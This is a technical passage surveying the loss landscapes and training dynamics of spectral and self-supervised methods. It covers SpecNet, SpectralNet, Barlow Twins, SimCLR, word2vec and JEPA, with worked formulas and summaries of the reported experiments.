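For a free matrix, the neighbour gradient is exact, because a step changes only the rows in the batch. For a network, every step changes all the rows, so the stored copy becomes slightly outdated. On a data set of 2,000 points in the shape of a noisy half-circle ("one moon"), the results were as follows:

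| Method | Gradient | Free matrix Y | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecNet1 | Full | Converges | Accurate |
| SpecNet1 | Neighbour | Converges | Poor |
| SpecNet1 | Local | Does not converge | Poor |
| SpecNet2 | Full | Converges | Accurate |
| SpecNet2 | Neighbour | Converges | Accurate |
| SpecNet2 | Local | Does not converge | Poor |

SpecNet1 with the neighbour gradient works for the matrix but fails for the network because of its constraint. The extra layer makes the outputs perpendicular on the neighbourhood of the current batch, but the next update of the weights changes the outputs everywhere else. Success on the matrix problem is therefore not enough to predict success with a network, at least for a constrained loss trained on batches. SpecNet2 has no constraint, and it still works with the outdated copy. This is a practical argument for losses like H, and the landscape theorems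 don't provide it.

The paper's other experiments repeat each run with ten random initialisations. On two interlocking half-circles, the two methods reached similar average clustering accuracy with the neighbour gradient, but SpecNet1's accuracy varied much more between runs.

The largest experiment used 20,000 MNIST images for training and 10,000 for testing. Chen and colleagues connected each image to its 16 nearest neighbours and trained on a laptop. They compared SpecNet2, which used the neighbour gradient with batches of 2, 4 or 8 images, with SpecNet1, which used the local gradient with batches of 45, 90 or 180. A batch of 2 has about 45 neighbours, so both methods handled similar numbers of images per step. With the smallest batches, SpecNet2 reached a lower loss on average, although its runs varied more. After 50 epochs, its outputs also looked more like the true eigenvectors on both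 the training and test images.

This experiment meets several requirements that the comparison by Li and colleagues does not. The runs start from random weights, and the plots show how far the loss is above the global minimum over all matrices Y. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because a network with too few weights, an outdated gradient or a bad critical point could each keep the loss above the minimum. Running the same network with exact gradients and increasing width would help separate these causes.

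### Repeated runs and small gaps

Ben-Ari, Yacobi and Shaham (2025), in *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP*, tested whether different random starts lead to the same solution by training SpectralNet 100 times on a noisy half-circle embedded in ten dimensions. In every run, the outputs spanned almost exactly the right subspace on both training and test data. The individual columns rarely matched the eigenvectors, because rotating the outputs doesn't change the loss and each run ended at a different rotation.

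They recover the eigenvectors cheaply after training. If the outputs are VQ, where V holds the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian L and Q is an unknown rotation, then

(VQ)ᵀL(VQ) = QᵀΛQ

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The left-hand side is a small matrix with one row per output, which Ben-Ari and colleagues estimate by averaging over a few minibatches. Diagonalising it gives both Q and the eigenvalues. The repeated runs are good evidence against bad minima, but only for a small and simple data set and for SpectralNet's constrained loss.

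Small eigengaps are a problem for networks as well. In their paper on the orbital minimisation method, Ryu and colleagues trained networks to find the top 11 eigenfunctions for agents moving at random through grid-shaped mazes and rooms. The input was the agent's position, and each environment supplied a million recorded moves. They trained for 80,000 epochs, with four random runs per environment, and measured the cosine similarity between each output and the true eigenfunction. The network did well in most environments but poorly in two mazes and two sets of rooms, all of which had very small gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues.

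Ryu and colleagues argue that low similarity in these cases does not necessarily mean that learning failed. They are right about the loss, since mixing nearly tied eigenvectors barely raises it. But this also means that we can't tell from similarity scores alone whether a run is still converging slowly or has stopped at a saddle. We would also need the loss and the subspace error.

Recent neural eigensolvers for physics can need hundreds of thousands of training steps and may have trouble finding the desired eigenvalues, according to *Low-Fidelity FDM Spectral Guidance for Neural Eigenvalue Solvers* (Chaudhary, Padmanaban and Hazra, 2026). The paper's approach first solves the problem on a coarse grid with a classical method, then uses the approximate eigenvalues as fixed shifts while the network trains. The shifts can be rough because they only have to indicate the relevant part of the spectrum.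 On five test problems in ten dimensions, this combination was more accurate overall than the purely neural methods and needed eight to ten times fewer iterations. The results show that rough classical estimates of the eigenvalues can greatly shorten training, but they do not test the landscape theory, because the training procedure is a version of the inverse power method and does not minimise H.

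## Self-supervised networks that learn one eigenvector at a time

Some of the clearest steps in training appear in networks that learn features from unlabelled images. The loss in the main example resembles H, but its global minima do not single out the leading eigenvectors. Training finds those eigenvectors because it starts from small weights.

### Barlow Twins as a matrix problem

Self-supervised methods for images usually train a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image. A network could do this by giving every image the same output, so each method also needs a way to keep the outputs diverse. Barlow Twins pushes C, the matrix of average products between the outputs for the two copies, towards the identity. Ones on the diagonal mean that each output agrees across the copies, and zeros elsewhere mean that different outputs carry different information.

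Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a simplified version for a linear model f(x) = Wx with r outputs. They weight all entries of C equally, drop a normalisation step and make C symmetric. For n pairs of copies (xᵢ, xᵢ′), this gives C = WΓWᵀ with

Γ = (1/2n) Σᵢ (xᵢxᵢ′ᵀ + xᵢ′xᵢᵀ)

and the loss is

L(W) = ‖WΓWᵀ − I‖²

For a unit vector v, vᵀΓv is the average product of the two copies' components along v. An eigenvalue of Γ is therefore large if the inputs vary a lot along its eigenvector and the alterations preserve that variation. It is negative if the component tends to change sign between copies. Gradient flow on L obeys

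dW/dt = −4(WΓWᵀ − I)WΓ

In the simplest start, each output direction follows a different eigenvector of Γ. If W has length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue γ, the flow gives ds/dt = 4γs(1 − γs²). The matching eigenvalue of C is x = γs², which obeys

dx/dt = 8γx(1 − x)

This is the logistic equation again. From a small start, x reaches half its final value at a time of about

τⱼ = −ln(sⱼ(0)²γⱼ) / (8γⱼ)

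For Γ = diag(3, 2, 1), three outputs and sⱼ(0) = 10⁻³, the three eigenvalues of C rise to 1 around times 0.53, 0.82 and 1.73. The loss starts at 3 and drops by 1 with each rise. On H, an eigenvalue of YYᵀ grows to the matching eigenvalue of A. Here every eigenvalue of C grows to 1, so the final C does not show which direction was most important.

### Many minima with zero loss

If Γ is positive definite, substituting V = WΓ^½ turns the loss into ‖VVᵀ − I‖², which does not contain Γ. This is zero whenever the rows of V are orthonormal, whatever subspace they span. Any r eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues can therefore reach zero loss, as can mixtures of them, so L is not a spectral loss under the definition used so far.

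The landscape is still benign if Γ has at least r positive eigenvalues. At a critical point with positive loss, some output direction is empty. If the point consists of eigenvectors, the loss has curvature −4γᵢ along the change that fills this direction with a missing vᵢ. Gradient descent can therefore escape these saddles and find a global minimum, but the landscape does not determine which one.

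A model with one output shows what does. For Γ = diag(3, 2, 1) and W = (a, b, c), the loss is (3a² + 2b² + c² − 1)², and its minima form an ellipsoid. Under gradient flow the three entries grow or shrink like exp(3u), exp(2u) and exp(u), where u is a clock that they share. The flow stops as soon as 3a² + 2b² + c² reaches 1. The table gives the share of this sum that each eigenvector contributes at the end:

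| Start | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.001, 0.001, 0.001) | 99% | 1% | below 0.1% |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| (1, 1, 1) | 22% | 35% | 42% |

The last start is too large, so the flow shrinks W, and the leading component shrinks fastest. A small start leads to the top eigenvector because it gives the leading component the most time to outgrow the others.

Simon and colleagues prove that the top r eigenvectors give the zero-loss solution of least norm, unique up to rotation. This is easy to see for single eigenvectors, since reaching x = 1 along vⱼ takes a squared length of 1/γⱼ, which is smallest for the largest eigenvalue. But the theorem about norms does not prove that gradient flow finds this solution. For generic small starts they argue that a wrong component along vₖ, in the output direction that vⱼ fills, only grows to order

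α^(1 − γₖ/γⱼ)

where α is the scale of the start. They call this an informal derivation and conjecture that it can become a formal proof. The proof by Min and Vidal for general small starts covers H but not L.

By this formula, the error also depends strongly on the eigengap. With eigenvalues 3 and 2 and α = 10⁻³, the wrong component reaches about 0.1. With eigenvalues 2 and 1.99, it reaches 0.97, and keeping it to 0.1 would require α = 10⁻²⁰⁰. The error on L is permanent because the flow stops when the loss is zero, whereas on H it keeps shrinking as long as training continues, so a small gap only causes a delay.

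### The linear model and very wide networks

To test the formulas, Simon and colleagues took 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and cropped each one twice at random. They trained a linear model with ten outputs from random weights of size 10⁻⁷. In the theory, the j-th eigenvector has an effective starting length of about 10⁻⁷·√(r − j + 1), because it can only grow in output directions that the earlier ones have not filled. With these lengths, the predicted step times and eigenvalue curves agreed closely with the run, and the loss fell from 10 in steps of one.

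The theory extends to any model that is linear in fixed features of the input, including an infinitely wide network with a constant tangent kernel. The solution depends only on inner products between feature vectors, so a 2n-by-2n matrix built from the kernel replaces Γ and has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Among all outputs with zero loss, the theory predicts those with the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel. If the two copies of each image are identical, training finds the top eigenvectors of the kernel, which is kernel principal component analysis.

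Fleissner and colleagues' proof that the kernel stays nearly constant requires a starting loss below 1, so it does not cover training that starts near zero, where the initial loss is about r.

### ResNets

Simon and colleagues also studied a network far from this limit. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on the STL-10 photographs with three losses. These were Barlow Twins, SimCLR, which is a contrastive method that compares the angles between outputs, and VICReg, which penalises low variance within outputs and correlation between them. They multiplied the usual initial weights by about 0.09 for Barlow Twins and SimCLR and 0.13 for VICReg, and lowered the learning rate.

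With all three losses, the eigenvalues of the outputs grew one after another, and the loss dropped at each step. Eigenvalues in hidden layers, which the theory does not cover, rose at the same times. Starting from small weights lowered accuracy by a few per cent when a linear classifier used the learned features. Simon and colleagues had tuned the starting scale to make the steps clear without slowing training too much, so these runs show that clear steps can occur but do not establish that they are typical.

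Under standard settings the steps were weaker. Many eigenvalues were not small at the start, but they still separated into a group that had grown and a group that had not, with few in between. Over time, eigenvalues moved from the lower group to the upper one. With Barlow Twins and VICReg they seemed to move a few at a time. SimCLR gave clearer steps, visible even in the loss. This surprised Simon and colleagues, who invited others to replicate it. They did not immediately see steps with BYOL, a method without negative pairs in which a network learns to predict the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself.

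The kernel theory also predicts which features a network learns. Predictions from the kernel at the start of training were poor, so Simon and colleagues computed the kernel after training instead, for networks with 50 outputs and moderately small starts. The table gives the fraction of the learned subspace that each prediction captures:

| Loss | Theory with the final kernel | Top eigenvectors of the final kernel | Random subspace |
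|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.025 |
| SimCLR | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| VICReg | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.025 |

All the scores are far above chance. But a kernel computed after training already reflects what the network learned, so the scores are weaker evidence than a prediction made before training. The scores in the second column are calculated without information about which images form pairs, and they are almost as high as those for the full theory. The match therefore depends more on the trained kernel than on the matrix that replaces Γ.

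### Do the steps show saddles?

Simon and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of C for Barlow Twins and of the outputs' covariance matrix for the other losses, but not the curvature of the loss during the pauses. In the linear model, each pause is near a strict saddle, because the outputs still barely vary in some direction and the loss has negative curvature along the weight change that would increase that variation. They conjecture that the same is true for ResNets. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) also cites their runs as an empirical example of saddle-to-saddle learning, but its theory covers only the escape from the first saddle.

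Learning in sequence does not require saddles. Ordinary regression with a constant kernel has a convex loss but still fits the components with large eigenvalues first. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) describes another case in sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that takes its gradient at a nearby point with higher loss. Minor features dominate at first and major ones take over later, without any saddle escape. This effect does not arise under conventional gradient descent, so it is unlikely to explain the ResNet runs.

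Nor do saddles always produce a sequence: on a loss with the same saddles, orthogonalised gradient descent learns all components at once.

The shape of the learning curves is better evidence of escape from saddles than the order in which the eigenvalues grow. In regression each component starts to grow immediately, whereas near a saddle it stays small for a time that depends on its starting size. The ResNet eigenvalues stay small before they rise, and smaller initial weights gave clearer steps and slower training, as expected if the network is escaping saddles. A sharper test would vary only the initial scale. In the linear model, making the initial weights ten times smaller delays step j by ln(100)/(8γⱼ), whatever the original scale. In a deep network the delay before the first step could grow much faster as the initial weights shrink, because shrinking several layers at once can produce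 a flat saddle.

Measuring the curvature of the loss would show more directly whether ResNets pause near saddles. An iterative eigensolver can estimate the lowest curvature of a large network without storing the matrix of second derivatives. If the saddle explanation is right, the gradient during a pause should be small, and the curvature should be negative in a direction that increases the next eigenvalue. Until someone makes these measurements, the saddle explanation for ResNets is plausible but unproven.

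### Word vectors, where the minimum is unique

In a later test on real data, the loss itself determines the answer. The word2vec method gives every word a vector such that words that often occur together have vectors with large dot products. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, approximated its loss near zero by a polynomial of degree four. With a suitable weighting of word pairs, this becomes

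(g/4)‖WWᵀ − M‖²

up to a constant, where g is a positive number and row i of W is the vector of word i. Entry (i, j) of M measures how far the co-occurrence of the two words departs from independence, relative to the average of the actual and independent frequencies. The loss is H with a different constant, so for an M with enough positive eigenvalues its minimisers are the top eigenvectors up to rotation. Because W is a free matrix, the landscape results for the ambient problem apply directly.

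They trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. The singular values of W rose in steps, in good agreement with the theory even though the run used minibatches and a start that was not small. The leading directions corresponded to topics: biography, government and geography. On a standard test of analogies ("man is to woman as king is to what?"), the results were:

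| Method | Correct analogies |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Gradient descent on the approximate loss | 65.1% |
| Best rank-200 approximation of M, computed directly | 66.3% |

Gradient descent's score was close to that of the true minimum, which suggests that it had nearly reached the minimum. Computing the minimum directly was often faster, taking about ten minutes on one graphics card. The steps were less distinct in word2vec, where the singular vectors mixed somewhat during training, probably because word2vec's weighting only approximates the one in the theory.

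*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found the same order in a simplified language model whose word and context vectors are free parameters. With squared-error loss and a small initialization, the model learns the i-th component at a time inversely proportional to its singular value.

### Contrastive learning and the changing kernel

Calder and Lee (2026) argue in *Dynamics Over Landscape*, first posted in 2025, that the loss cannot explain SimCLR's success either. Once a network gives all altered copies of an image the same output, the loss depends only on how the outputs spread over a sphere. Swapping the outputs for a cat image and a ship image leaves the loss unchanged, so arrangements that ignore the classes can have as low a loss as those that respect them.

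They also claim that many class-scrambling arrangements, in which images of different classes share a few points on the sphere, are strict local minima. This claim is too strong, because the proof only considers changes that move all the images at one point together, and two different images at the same point repel each other under this loss. If the data sit at two opposite points in equal numbers, splitting one of the groups lowers the loss at second order for every setting of the method's temperature parameter, so with free outputs that arrangement is a strict saddle.

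The argument about exchanged outputs still holds when different images share no altered copies, and in that case it also applies to the spectral contrastive loss. The graph that HaoChen and colleagues define then splits into one disconnected piece per image, so the top eigenvalue occurs once for every image and the leading eigenvectors are not unique. Something other than the loss must determine which ones the network learns. Simon and colleagues think that real data sets are nearly always in this situation.

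Calder and Lee analyse a network with a single output, two classes and small initial outputs, whose tangent kernel K changes during training. Let v be the unit vector that is positive on one class and negative on the other. If vᵀKv is large enough over a short period, the difference between the classes grows exponentially and overtakes the spread within them, although some outliers may still overlap. When the outputs are near zero, the loss has the same negative curvature in every direction that separates one image from another, so the growth rates differ only because of K. Γ has the same role in the Barlow Twins model.

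The theorem assumes that the alterations link images of the same class much more than images of different classes. An experiment with points on three concentric rings shows how much this matters. With rotations by any angle, the network separated the rings in fewer than 1,000 steps. With rotations of at most 45 degrees, it needed about 2,500. Random noise gave no separation, and rotations confined to half a ring gave six clusters instead of three.

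In four further experiments, on synthetic rings, photographs, heat-equation data and film reviews, vᵀKv rose sharply before the classes separated. Calder and Lee leave open why the kernel develops this way. They object to analyses that keep the kernel fixed, and Simon and colleagues' results support that objection, because the initial kernel gave them poor predictions. Both studies still trace the choice of features to growth from a small start, but Calder and Lee describe the growth of a single direction rather than a sequence.

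### When zero is not a saddle

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the network's output for one view of an input from another view, such as a partly masked copy. It has no negative pairs, so the network can reach zero prediction error by outputting zero for every input. The usual safeguards against this are a separate predictor and a target network whose weights are a moving average of the main network's weights. In *Drive vs. Decay* (October 2026), De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues asked when a linear JEPA leaves this zero state.

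Near zero, with the predictor held fixed, each direction grows or shrinks at the rates ρ that solve

ρ² + (β + σ)ρ + βσ(1 − μ) = 0

Here σ is the strength of the decay that the predictor causes, μ is the ratio of the driving force to that decay, and β is the speed of the moving average. If μ > 1, one solution is positive and the direction grows, but if μ < 1, the direction shrinks and the network cannot learn it from a small start. Zero can therefore be stable here, whereas in the Barlow Twins model it is a strict saddle whenever Γ has a positive eigenvalue. The theorems about strict saddles also do not apply directly, because the updates leave out the target's dependence on the weights and so are not the gradient of a single fixed loss.

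The moving average affects only how fast a direction grows, not whether it grows. With σ = 1 and μ = 2, the growth rate is 0.41 for β = 1 and 0.0098 for β = 0.01. Enlarging the predictor's weights lowers μ in proportion and can cause collapse.

The number of directions with μ > 1 also limits the rank of the part of the network that grows. De Melo Costa and colleagues tested this in 810 training runs on three tabular datasets. The correlation between the predicted limit and the measured rank of the outputs was 0.91 on two of them and 0.62 on the third, whose leading eigenvalues are nearly equal. They did not extend this numerical link to images, but they did test a remedy there that follows from the theory, which is to start the predictor close to the identity. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, from 37.1% to 42.7%.

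The analysis covers escape from zero but does not establish a sequence of steps. It does qualify Simon and colleagues' conjecture that stepwise learning is generic for suitable losses. BYOL also has a predictor and a slow target, so some directions may never leave zero and others may grow very slowly. That could be why its steps were hard to see, but no one has measured μ in those runs.
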